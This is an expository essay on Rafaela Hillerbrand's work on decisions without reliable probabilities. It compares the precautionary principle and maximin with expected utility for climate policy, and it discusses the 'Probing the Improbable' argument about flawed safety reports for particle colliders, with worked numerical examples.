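# Rafaela Hillerbrand on the precautionary principle and decisions without reliable probabilities

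## Who Hillerbrand is, and the decision rules she compares

Rafaela Hillerbrand is a philosopher and physicist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. She writes about how people should decide on technologies when nobody knows the probability of harm, or when the available estimate is unreliable. She holds doctorates in philosophy (Erlangen, 2003) and theoretical physics (Münster, 2007), and from 2006 to 2008 she was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. According to *Prof. Dr. Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand*, her profile page at ITAS, her present institute, she then led a group on the ethics of energy technology at Aachen, moved to Delft in 2012 and has been a professor in Karlsruhe since 2015. With Sabine Roeser, Per Sandin and Martin Peterson she edited the *Handbook of Risk Theory* (2012), which has 46 chapters in two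 volumes. *Rafaela Hillerbrand*, a profile from 4TU, a network of Dutch technical universities, describes the common theme of her research as the reach and limits of quantitative methods in science, and how ethics and politics can deal with information that isn't quantified.

When probabilities are available, the standard rule in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. When probabilities are missing, many philosophers and governments turn to the precautionary principle, which loosely says that it is better to be safe than sorry. Hillerbrand compared these rules in two papers on climate change, and in the second she found both inadequate for that case. Her objections depend on exact statements of the rules, and the precautionary principle in particular has several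 versions.

### Risk, uncertainty, and doubts without a number

Hillerbrand defined her terms in *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, a 2008 paper with the climate scientist Michael Ghil. An action under risk is one whose possible outcomes all have some frequency of occurrence, and an action under uncertainty is one for which no reliable estimates of those frequencies exist. A motor insurer with decades of accident records decides under risk, while a government that wants to know how a warmer climate will affect farming in Africa, and migration as a result, decides under uncertainty. Hillerbrand and Ghil trace the distinction's popularity to the debates over civil nuclear power.

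Their usage is close to the textbook one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties "decision under risk" to known probabilities, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a further category, ignorance, for cases where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. "Deep uncertainty" is a later name for the severe form of uncertainty. Hansson and Hillerbrand differ on how many real decisions count as decisions under risk. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, held that only idealised cases such as fair dice and coins are clear-cut risk, and that anyone who treats a real decision that way has chosen to simplify it. Hillerbrand includes some real decisions. In her 2009 paper in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice*, she counts reactor safety and nuclear waste disposal among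 the problems with a reliable basis for probabilities, and climate change among those without one.

A forecast can be very vague and still be quantified. Suppose nobody knows the true value of a parameter in a climate model. Modellers can run the model many times with different plausible values and record the warming that results, which gives them a probability distribution. The distribution may be extremely wide, but it gives every amount of warming a weight that a decision-maker can use directly in a calculation. Hillerbrand and Ghil do not think a very broad or lopsided distribution threatens the foundations of expected utility, though they call it awkward because people then have to discuss how averse to risk they should be.

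Doubt about the model itself is harder to handle. If the equations leave out an important mechanism, every run leaves it out, whatever value the parameter takes, and the spread of results does not reflect the omission. A narrow spread may mean only that all the runs share the same mistake. Hillerbrand (2009) makes this distinction in *Unsicherheiten in der Klimavorhersage als Herausforderung für die Entscheidungstheorie*, the German version of her paper. Modellers can quantify the uncertainty that comes from unknown parameters or starting values, but can quantify it only partly, or not at all, when the model does not represent all the relevant causes, either because nobody fully understands them or because computers are not powerful enough to resolve them.

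Estimating the harm from greenhouse gases takes a chain of forecasts: scenarios of future emissions, then climate models, then "impact models", which economists use to estimate how a changed climate will affect human lives. The published temperature ranges come from the climate models. Hillerbrand thinks the most serious unquantified uncertainty is in the emissions scenarios and the impact models, where nobody can say how well the models capture the causes at work.

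Such doubt still contains information. Scientists usually have views on how far to trust a result, including the theory and method behind it and even the group that did the work. Hillerbrand and Ghil call these views higher-order beliefs, and observe that people learn to form them by working in a field and can only rarely turn them into a probability. Some techniques attempt this. In a Delphi exercise, several experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds; decision markets serve a similar purpose. These techniques may put a figure on some of the doubt about a model, but Hillerbrand claims that some doubt will remain unquantified. A figure obtained this way is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that an event will occur. Hillerbrand gave different answers in 2008 and 2009 to the question of whether subjective probabilities can fill the gaps in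 climate forecasts.

### The precautionary principle in three versions

The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

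Hillerbrand classes Principle 15 as a weak form of the precautionary principle. In the Intergenerational Justice Review she calls it a "meta-criterion" that provides "no distinct directive". Suppose several governments suspect, without proof, that an industrial solvent is poisoning groundwater. One bans the solvent, another taxes it, and a third works out the cost of both measures and does nothing because it judges neither worth the money. All three have complied with Principle 15. A government would breach it only by refusing to consider any measure until the toxicologists had finished their work. The principle therefore rules out lack of proof as a reason for delay, but some other rule has to determine which measure to take, if any.

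Other philosophers share this reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, on one interpretation, the Rio wording is a rule about which arguments are admissible. It also reports that the philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the wording constrains the choice of decision rule. Steel reasons that if uncertainty must not block action, governments need procedures that still work under uncertainty, and some traditional forms of cost-benefit analysis do not. His argument rules out some methods, but it does not settle what a government should do about the solvent.

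Hillerbrand takes her strong form from a meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, where 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a statement. It appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting. When an activity threatens harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the activity. Compared with Rio, the bar is lower, since the harm need be neither serious nor irreversible, and the central sentence has no proviso about cost. Above all, it is a demand for measures, where Principle 15 only disallows an excuse. (The English text of Hillerbrand's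 2009 paper omits the word "even" from the quotation, which changes its sense. Her German version keeps it.)

In 2008 Hillerbrand and Ghil had used a different wording. They found the legal usage vague and preferred the sense that the German philosopher Hans Jonas had popularized in ethics with his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In their formulation, people must abandon an action unless they can be certain that it has no potential to cause severe or irreversible harm to present or future generations. This is the strictest version discussed here. The Wingspread participants left open which precautions to take, so a filter on the chimney might satisfy them, but the version from Jonas requires giving up the activity altogether. For greenhouse gases, that means ending emissions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Jonas with a milder idea, his "heuristic of fear", which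 advises giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones and so mainly concerns what to believe.

### Maximin and expected utility

A government could not use any of these wordings to rank several possible measures. Hillerbrand needed a version that could do this in order to compare precaution with expected utility, and in 2009 she took one from decision theory. She reads the strong form as a variant of minimax, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however uncertain that outcome may be. The same rule is called maximin when it is stated in terms of well-being instead of harm.

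The last clause connects the rule with Wingspread. People who follow the Wingspread statement act on a threat before they have evidence of how likely it is, and a maximin calculation doesn't use likelihoods. Hillerbrand adds the comparison of worst cases across all the options, which she presents as an interpretation. Some philosophers instead treat precaution as a standard of evidence for regulators, or as a procedure for deciding who has to prove what.

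She says that she follows the philosopher Stephen Gardiner "loosely". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, recommends maximin only when probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are credible. Hillerbrand states the rule without these restrictions, so a case that counts against her version may be one where Gardiner does not recommend maximin.

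Expected utility takes account of every outcome, good and bad. Doorn (2012), in a review of the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, quotes the editors' definition: the value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option A with n possible outcomes,

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each u is the utility of an outcome and each p its probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest EU.

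In the handbook the utilities reflect the desires of whoever makes the decision. Hillerbrand means something more demanding when she writes about climate. Hillerbrand and Ghil begin with the total welfare of everyone an action affects,

U = λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + …

where U₁ is the welfare of the first person and λ₁ the weight which that person receives. Giving everybody the same weight expresses Jeremy Bentham's principle that each person counts for one. The expected utility of a policy is then this total, worked out for each possible outcome and averaged with the probabilities as weights. People who are not yet born belong in the sum as well.

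An example with invented numbers shows when the two rules lead to different choices. An agency faces a possible disaster and has two options. Option 1 prevents the disaster completely but is certain to cost 10. Option 2 costs nothing upfront but loses 1,000 if the disaster happens. Let p be the probability that the disaster happens if the agency does not prevent it.

| | Disaster comes unless prevented | No disaster in any case | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
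|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: pay for prevention | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Option 2: save the cost | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 × p |

An agency that follows maximin compares −10 with −1,000 and pays for prevention. It pays whether p is 50% or one in a billion, because maximin doesn't use p. An agency that maximises expected utility compares −10 with −1,000 × p, and pays only if p is greater than 1%. If p is 5%, option 2 has an expected utility of −50, so the agency pays for prevention. If p is 0.1%, the expected utility is −1, so it doesn't pay. The threshold is the cost of prevention divided by the loss. If prevention cost 900, the threshold would rise to 90%, but the maximin agency would still pay.

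The agency using maximin only has to rank the outcomes from better to worse, as Hillerbrand remarks in a note to the 2009 paper. The agency using expected utility has to know how much worse one outcome is than another, because this affects the threshold. If the disaster meant a loss of 500 instead of 1,000, the threshold would double to 2%. This agency also has to know p, or at least enough about p to compare it with the threshold.

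Suppose the agency's experts think that p is either 0.1% or 5% and regard the two values as equally likely. Although one value is fifty times the other, the agency can average them to get 2.55%. Option 2 then has an expected utility of −25.5, so the agency chooses prevention. Now suppose the experts can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, and decline to weight the values in that range because their model may lack a mechanism. The expected utility of option 2 could then be anywhere from −1 to −50. Option 1, at −10, falls inside that range, so the agency can't use the formula to choose between them. If the range were 2% to 5%, the agency could choose prevention without a single figure for p, because every value in the range favours it.

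## Greenhouse gas emissions: why she rejects both precaution and standard expected utility

Hillerbrand's argument about climate policy starts from a moral dilemma, in which people cannot fulfil two duties at once. They have a duty to future generations, whom greenhouse gases may harm, and another to people alive now who lack safe water or schooling. Hillerbrand and Ghil illustrated the conflict in 2008 with two recent estimates. The economist Nicholas Stern thought the world could avoid the major hazards of climate change for about 1% of its output, or $450 billion a year. A 2006 estimate from the World Water Forum put the cost of giving 80% of rural Africans access to water and sanitation by 2015 at $1.3 billion a year. Societies give up only a limited amount for altruistic purposes, so spending on one cause leaves less for the others.

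The sums do not show that anyone had to choose between the climate and the water programme. The water programme would have taken about 0.3% of Stern's figure, so a world willing to spend $450 billion on the climate could have paid for both. Hillerbrand also concedes, in a note to her 2009 paper, that no single decision-maker controls such a budget. The comparison does support the weaker claim that nobody can call climate change the most urgent use of money without having looked at the other uses. Hillerbrand and Ghil complain that politicians and philosophers usually skip this step and derive a duty to cut emissions directly from the output of climate models.

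A temperature forecast comes from the middle of the chain, before the impact models. Hillerbrand and Ghil value the climate only for what it does to people and other sentient beings, so they can't call two degrees of warming good or bad without knowing its effect on harvests, homes and health. Impact models try to estimate these effects, mostly in money. They commonly leave out psychological suffering, and they discount future losses at a rate that Hillerbrand and Ghil call fairly arbitrary. Even a perfect impact model would give only the harm from emissions. Whether people have a duty to prevent that harm also depends on what else the same resources could achieve and on what future people will need. To show how such needs can change, they borrow an example from Jesse Ausubel. In 1912 icebergs were a major climatic threat to travel between Europe and North America, and one of them sank the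 Titanic, with 1,513 deaths, but fifty years later passengers could cross the ocean by jet.

Hillerbrand does not argue for waiting. She points out in the Intergenerational Justice Review that the climate responds slowly, so by the time particular effects appear it may be too late for a systematic response. Governments therefore have to decide with the forecasts they already have. She leaves open whether they should cut emissions now or adapt later, and focuses on the rule they should use to decide.

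### The 2008 argument: from precaution to expected utility

Hillerbrand and Ghil consider the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which they take from Jonas. Emitting greenhouse gases fails its test because nobody can be certain that the gases will do no severe harm. A drastic cut in emissions may also fail if it uses up money that would have kept people alive. They argue that in almost all practical cases, acting and not acting may both have unacceptable consequences, so the principle rules out every option.

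A defender could reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On that view, a power station's emissions would break the rule but failing to dig a well would not, so the principle would give an answer after all. Hillerbrand and Ghil acknowledge that their objection holds only if there is no such moral difference between acts and omissions. In their own theory, the morality of an action depends only on its effect on overall welfare, so the distinction carries no weight. They defend the theory on the grounds that it extends to uncertain outcomes and can handle conflicts of duty, but they don't argue against the distinction itself, so a reader who accepts it can reject their objection.

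Hillerbrand and Ghil move directly from the failure of precaution to expected utility, with subjective probabilities for consequences that have no known frequency. This inference is too quick, because precaution may be incomplete without expected utility being usable. In the same paper, they concede that scientists can rarely turn their confidence in a theory or a method into a probability. To get around this, they would have scientists carry out the cost-benefit analysis under rules set by decision-makers, since scientists know best how far to trust their own models.

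### 2009: the case against maximin

A year later, writing alone, Hillerbrand rejected expected utility as well. She also changed her objection to precaution. She now read the principle as maximin, which usually does recommend an option, and argued that it can recommend the wrong one.

Hillerbrand grants, for the sake of argument, that the worst outcome of climate change would be worse than any other human suffering, present or future. Maximin then requires preventing that outcome whatever the sacrifice, even if the assumptions behind it are unrealistic. Part of the burden falls on people who are poor today, whose suffering is certain. Scientists may be unable to quantify the worst case, but they know it is uncertain, and maximin makes no use of that knowledge. In the Intergenerational Justice Review, she says that anyone who wants to neglect this knowledge owes a good argument, and that she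 found none in the literature.

Gardiner's conditions for using maximin answer part of this. In the case Hillerbrand describes, the gains that people would give up include safe water, which they can hardly consider unimportant, and the option that maximin selects is itself unacceptable to those who go without. Gardiner's rule would therefore not apply, so Hillerbrand's objection does not count against it. If rich countries could pay the 1% out of luxuries, his conditions might well hold, and maximin would then seem much more reasonable. The disagreement is over who would bear the cost of cutting emissions, which we cannot tell from her two figures.

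Hopster (2021) defends precaution more fully in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*. In his version, governments ignore a threat unless the evidence makes it a real possibility. Past that threshold, the worse the harm, the less evidence a government needs before it acts. Its measures must be in proportion to how plausible and severe the threat is, and they must not do more harm than the threat itself. This form of precaution therefore does use what scientists know about likelihood.

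Hopster thinks cost-benefit analysis has more serious problems. The West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse and eventually raise the sea by about 3.3 metres, but scientists can't determine the rate of melting or the tipping point precisely. Analysts therefore can't give a precise recommendation unless they leave out the collapse, which is one of the worst things that could happen. This is a good argument against claiming false precision, but it helps less with Hillerbrand's dilemma. A government that wants to know whether a precaution would be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent still has to weigh a certain loss against one that has no agreed probability. Hopster leaves this to moral and political debate, which he admits may end in deadlock.

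### Why subjective probabilities do not fill the gap

The 2008 solution was to use subjective probabilities. The usual way to justify them is Bayesian. People start with a prior, an initial probability, and revise it as evidence comes in. Two engineers may begin with very different guesses about how often a machine fails, but after watching it run ten thousand times, their estimates will be close. Hillerbrand argues that this cannot happen with climate change, because nobody has a meaningful prior for most of the effects on human welfare, and the climate reacts so slowly that there is too little data to correct a bad one. A policy would therefore rest on the initial guess.

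She also considers the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace and treats all possible outcomes as equally probable. The economist John Harsanyi used it in the 1970s against Rawls, who favoured maximin. Hillerbrand replies that scientists do know something about which effects of climate change are more likely, and that equal weighting ignores this knowledge just as maximin does.

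Suppose the experts at the agency from the earlier table will say only that the probability of disaster is between 0.1% and 10%. Saving the money then has an expected utility anywhere from −1 to −100. Paying has an expected utility of −10, which again falls inside that range, so the calculation doesn't show which option is better. Equal weighting sets the probability at 50%, which gives saving the money an expected utility of −500, so the agency should pay. But the experts have already ruled out any probability above 10%.

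By 2014 Hillerbrand had also argued that uncertainties accumulate as each model's output is fed into the next. Suppose a harm occurs only if three forecasts all come true, and experts can say of each, given the ones before it, only that its probability is between 50% and 90%. The probability of the harm is then between 12.5% and 73%. She concluded that this cascade makes it impossible to express the uncertainties as probability estimates. That conclusion also requires at least one link for which nobody can supply a reliable number, since known probabilities could simply be multiplied together. She had placed such gaps in the emissions scenarios and the impact models. She thought that treating the uncertainties better would require overhauling the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, because it divides the fields among separate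 working groups.

In 2009 Hillerbrand contrasted climate change with nuclear power, for which she thought reliable probabilities were available, but the difference looks like one of degree. The German version of her paper is more careful than the English and adds "at least in part". That qualification matters because severe reactor accidents are too rare to give a simple frequency. Engineers instead take the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they know fairly well, and combine them in a model of how a reactor can fail. That model may leave out a route to disaster, which is the fault she finds in climate forecasts. At Fukushima, two years after her paper, a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors.

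### Testing the experts

Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, thinks that people who say "we don't know the probability" misunderstand subjective probability. It measures a degree of belief, and experts can report their beliefs about any clearly defined quantity. Their reports may be inaccurate, so Cooke proposes testing them.

Researchers ask each expert about quantities in the expert's own field whose true values the researchers know or will learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. In a study of information security with 13 experts and ten test questions, the best expert's ranges contained nine of the true values and the worst expert's contained one. Researchers can give more weight to the experts who did well. According to Cooke, weighting experts by performance scored better than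 weighting them equally in 45 of 62 such studies, when tested on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

The weights given to experts' estimates can change a forecast a great deal. In 2012, twelve experts estimated how much the Greenland ice sheet would add to sea level by 2100. Their estimates of the rise that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded ranged from 15 cm to 120 cm. The combined estimate was about 80 cm with equal weights and about 30 cm with performance weights.

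This partly answers Hillerbrand's objection, because experts' records on test questions are evidence for trusting one expert's numbers over another's. The evidence is weaker for a question about 2100, since nobody can check for decades whether skill on the test questions carries over. Greenland's ice also belongs to the climate stage of the chain. On the economic stage, Cooke is closer to Hillerbrand than his general position suggests. He asks how anyone would measure quantities such as society's preference for the present over the future, and says that models whose terms have no agreed definition are not ready for uncertainty analysis.

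### Choosing with a range

The agency may not need a single probability. Richard Bradley and his co-authors, in *Climate Change Assessments*, start from the IPCC's practice of giving a range of probabilities and stating how confident its experts are in that range, given how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its fifth assessment report, for example, the IPCC gave a chance of no more than 10%, with medium confidence, that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by more than 6°C.

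One rule for ranges of probabilities is to calculate each option's expected utility at every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule is cautious, but it differs from the maximin rule that Hillerbrand attacks. The difference appears in the agency's choices when prevention becomes expensive.

| Rule | Value of saving the money | Choice if prevention costs 10 | Choice if prevention costs 150 |
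|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −1,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Equal weighting | −500 | Pay | Pay |
| Expected utility across the range | −1 to −100 | No verdict | Save the money |
| Lowest expected utility in the range | −100 | Pay | Save the money |

Under the last rule, a decision-maker uses the experts' upper limit of 10%, and so does not spend 150 to avoid an expected loss of at most 100. Hopster similarly recommends that governments plan for the upper end of the realistic range.

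Bradley and his co-authors think this rule is still too blunt because it treats large and small decisions alike. They point out that a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome could describe a nuclear plant near a town or a passenger who boards a bus without a ticket. It seems reasonable to be more careful about the plant. They therefore adopt a model by Brian Hill in which higher stakes require more confidence, and so a wider range of probabilities. Say the agency's experts have medium confidence that the probability of disaster is between 0.1% and 0.8%, but high confidence only in the range up to 10%. If little is at stake, the agency uses the narrow range, finds that the expected loss from not paying is at most 8, and keeps the money. If a great deal is at stake, it uses the wide range and pays.

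Hillerbrand said that scientists' confidence in their models contains information that the standard rules can't use. Hill's model can use it, because confidence only has to be ranked, not quantified. But the model also needs ranges, and Hillerbrand doubts that anyone could give useful ones for parts of the chain. The model also leaves open how cautious to be. *Climate Change Assessments* treats that as a value judgement, which for climate policy should reflect people living in different places and at different times, so choosing a level of caution still involves the dilemma between the living and the unborn.

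### Her own proposal and its limits

Hillerbrand sets out her remedy in about a paragraph. Politicians, moral philosophers and others would first assign values to the possible outcomes. The experts who made the forecasts would then carry out the cost-benefit analysis, because only they know how much trust the models deserve. This keeps the division of labour from 2008 but drops the requirement that every doubt be expressed as a probability. For the method, she refers to work that parallels expected utility theory but does not need reliable priors, and gives Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions as an example.

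A belief function lets an expert leave some of the weight uncommitted. The agency's expert could assign 0.1% to disaster, 90% to no disaster, and 9.9% to "one or the other, I can't tell which". This is an honest record of what the expert knows, but it does not yet produce a decision, because the expected utility of saving the money again runs from −1 to −100, depending on where the uncommitted weight goes. Hillerbrand gives no rule for that weight and no worked example, and she does not explain how climate scientists and economists should combine their separate judgements.

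The method has also lost ground among specialists. Cooke counted terms in the proceedings of a leading conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. In 1985 "belief function" was the most common term, and "Bayes" made up 26% of the total. By 2012 "Bayes" made up 97%. This suggests that most researchers who had the choice preferred ordinary probabilities, though it doesn't show that belief functions are wrong.

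The forecasters she relies on may not be ready for the job either. According to *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014), climate research groups use their computer time to run models at higher resolution instead of trying many different plausible versions. Climate scientists therefore have little besides intuition for judging how much the models' flaws matter, and those who admit this may lose out to experts who claim smaller uncertainties.

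Hillerbrand restricts her conclusion to global warming and does not reject precaution in general. She thinks the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls showed only that the right rule depends on the details of the decision. In note 20 of the Intergenerational Justice Review paper, she adds that her argument needs refinement if the worst case is a singular event such as the end of human life on Earth. She does not say why, but one reason is that her objection to maximin weighs the certain suffering of people alive now against the uncertain suffering of people later, and an event that killed everyone would leave neither group better off. She thought current knowledge seemed to rule out such an outcome from climate change, and she refers to her paper with Ord and Sandberg for cases where it cannot be ruled out.

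## The particle collider: when a safety argument may itself be wrong

Climate scientists could not give Hillerbrand reliable probabilities for the harms that mattered to her. Physicists who defended particle colliders were far more confident, and reported either a tiny risk or no danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that such a report gives only the probability of disaster assuming its own argument is sound. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute when they wrote the paper, which the Journal of Risk Research published in 2010.

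Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its writers have worked out what follows from their theory, their data and their arithmetic, but they have not included the chance that they made a mistake. They could never include it fully, because any allowance for error would need a further argument, which could also be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

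P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The report's figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people can disagree only about the numbers they put into it.

In their example, Ord and colleagues set both unknown terms at one in a thousand. Their product is one in a million. The report's one in a billion adds almost nothing to this, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

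The same two values have very different effects on other estimates:

| Report's estimate | Estimate after allowing for a flaw | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.99% | Slightly lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million | Doubles |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times higher |
| Impossible | 1 in 1 million | No longer zero |

The correction therefore matters only when the report's estimate is very low and the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is negligible, but a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

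### How arguments fail

To judge P(¬A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Someone who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a theory of gravity. The model applies that theory to particular bodies, with their positions and speeds, and leaves out whatever seems not to matter. The calculations then produce a number. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and the calculations are correct:

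P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because of its theory. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

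Error rates in science and medicine give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. In one analysis of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. The estimated rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. A sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal had errors in about 11% of their statistical results.

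None of these figures measures the failure rate of a safety report. Journals retract a paper only after somebody notices a serious fault, so retractions should undercount serious flaws. But most of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes, which often leave the conclusion intact, and Ord and colleagues accept that physics may be more reliable than applied fields. One in a thousand is only a first guess for a published argument, though a reasonable one.

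### Strange matter at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, both caused public alarm. Critics feared three kinds of disaster. If the vacuum of space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. A collision might also create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which could convert the whole planet into strange matter. Or it might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

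The usual reply is the cosmic ray argument. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official safety report, pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the LHC can produce. They concluded that such collisions cannot be dangerous, because the Earth, the Sun and other bodies have survived them.

The argument needs care, because whatever a cosmic ray produces when it hits a target at rest flies onward at great speed, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something slow enough to stay in the Earth. An influential 1999 study for RHIC addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets they made would slow down, end up in new stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. The study put the risk below two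 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's upper limit on the risk.

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in the appeal to the Earth's survival. Even if disasters that destroy planets were common, every observer would live on a planet that had escaped so far, so we can infer little from our survival about how often planets are destroyed.

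They based their replacement argument on the Earth's age. If vacuum decay destroys regions of space at random, a higher rate means that fewer regions last long enough to form planets late, so observers are more likely to live on a planet that formed early. Since the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they calculated that the rate is at most about one disaster per billion years. According to the Brookhaven report, such events happen naturally at least 1,000 times more often than a collider would cause them, so they put the collider's risk below one in a trillion a year.

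Ord and colleagues say this corrected the flaw, but Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained its own fundamental error. A black hole or an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, so a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, and its formation date is no evidence about the risk. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it had planets yet. In their revised text, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the Earth's formation date only for that case. Kent also noted that the factor of 1,000 falls to 10 on the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions. The dispute supports the main claim of *Probing the Improbable* better than the paper's own account does, because experts found faults in both the original argument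 and its correction.

### Black holes at CERN

*Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson 2022) describes how the argument that colliders posed no danger from black holes changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely accept but have never observed. William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation, then questioned it.

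Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore built a case with three layers. They first gave several independent reasons to expect black holes to decay almost instantly. They then supposed that the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, which would slow down and stop inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. A black hole could avoid stopping only by losing its charge, but it would do so through quantum processes much like those behind Hawking radiation. Anyone who doubts that black holes evaporate therefore has reason to doubt that they would lose their charge.

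The last layer of the argument applies if black holes are both stable and neutral. How fast they would grow depends on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to change how gravity behaves. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the Sun would die before a black hole could damage the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are very dense old stars, long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, and found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

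Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer matters only if the ones before it have failed. But they think choosing pessimistic values is not enough, because it doesn't protect against a wrong theory or an arithmetic error.

Ord and colleagues then ask how small the remaining risk would have to be. A chance p of killing 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time, is at least as bad as the certain loss of 6.5 billion × p lives. Both people who maximise expected utility and people who are more cautious accept this. If society will tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they consider generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, or one in 650. They conclude that the safety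 report should not settle the matter until somebody has argued that this chance is that low.

The limit of 1,000 deaths is only an illustration, but whether the risk counts as acceptable depends heavily on the limit chosen. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent compared colliders with official policy on radiation and derived a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is millions of times stricter even without counting future generations. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a new experiment meets that limit. A reasonable limit would also depend on the collider's benefits, which *Probing the Improbable* does not estimate.

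### Objections

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument is as likely to lower a risk estimate as to raise it, and the one-in-ten estimate in the table above does fall slightly. But when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt is likely to raise it. This reasoning is right about the direction of the change but doesn't establish its size. If the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument were one in 100 million, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise by only about 1%.

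A second worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) links this worry to "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody warns of a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to require action. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil with a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out.

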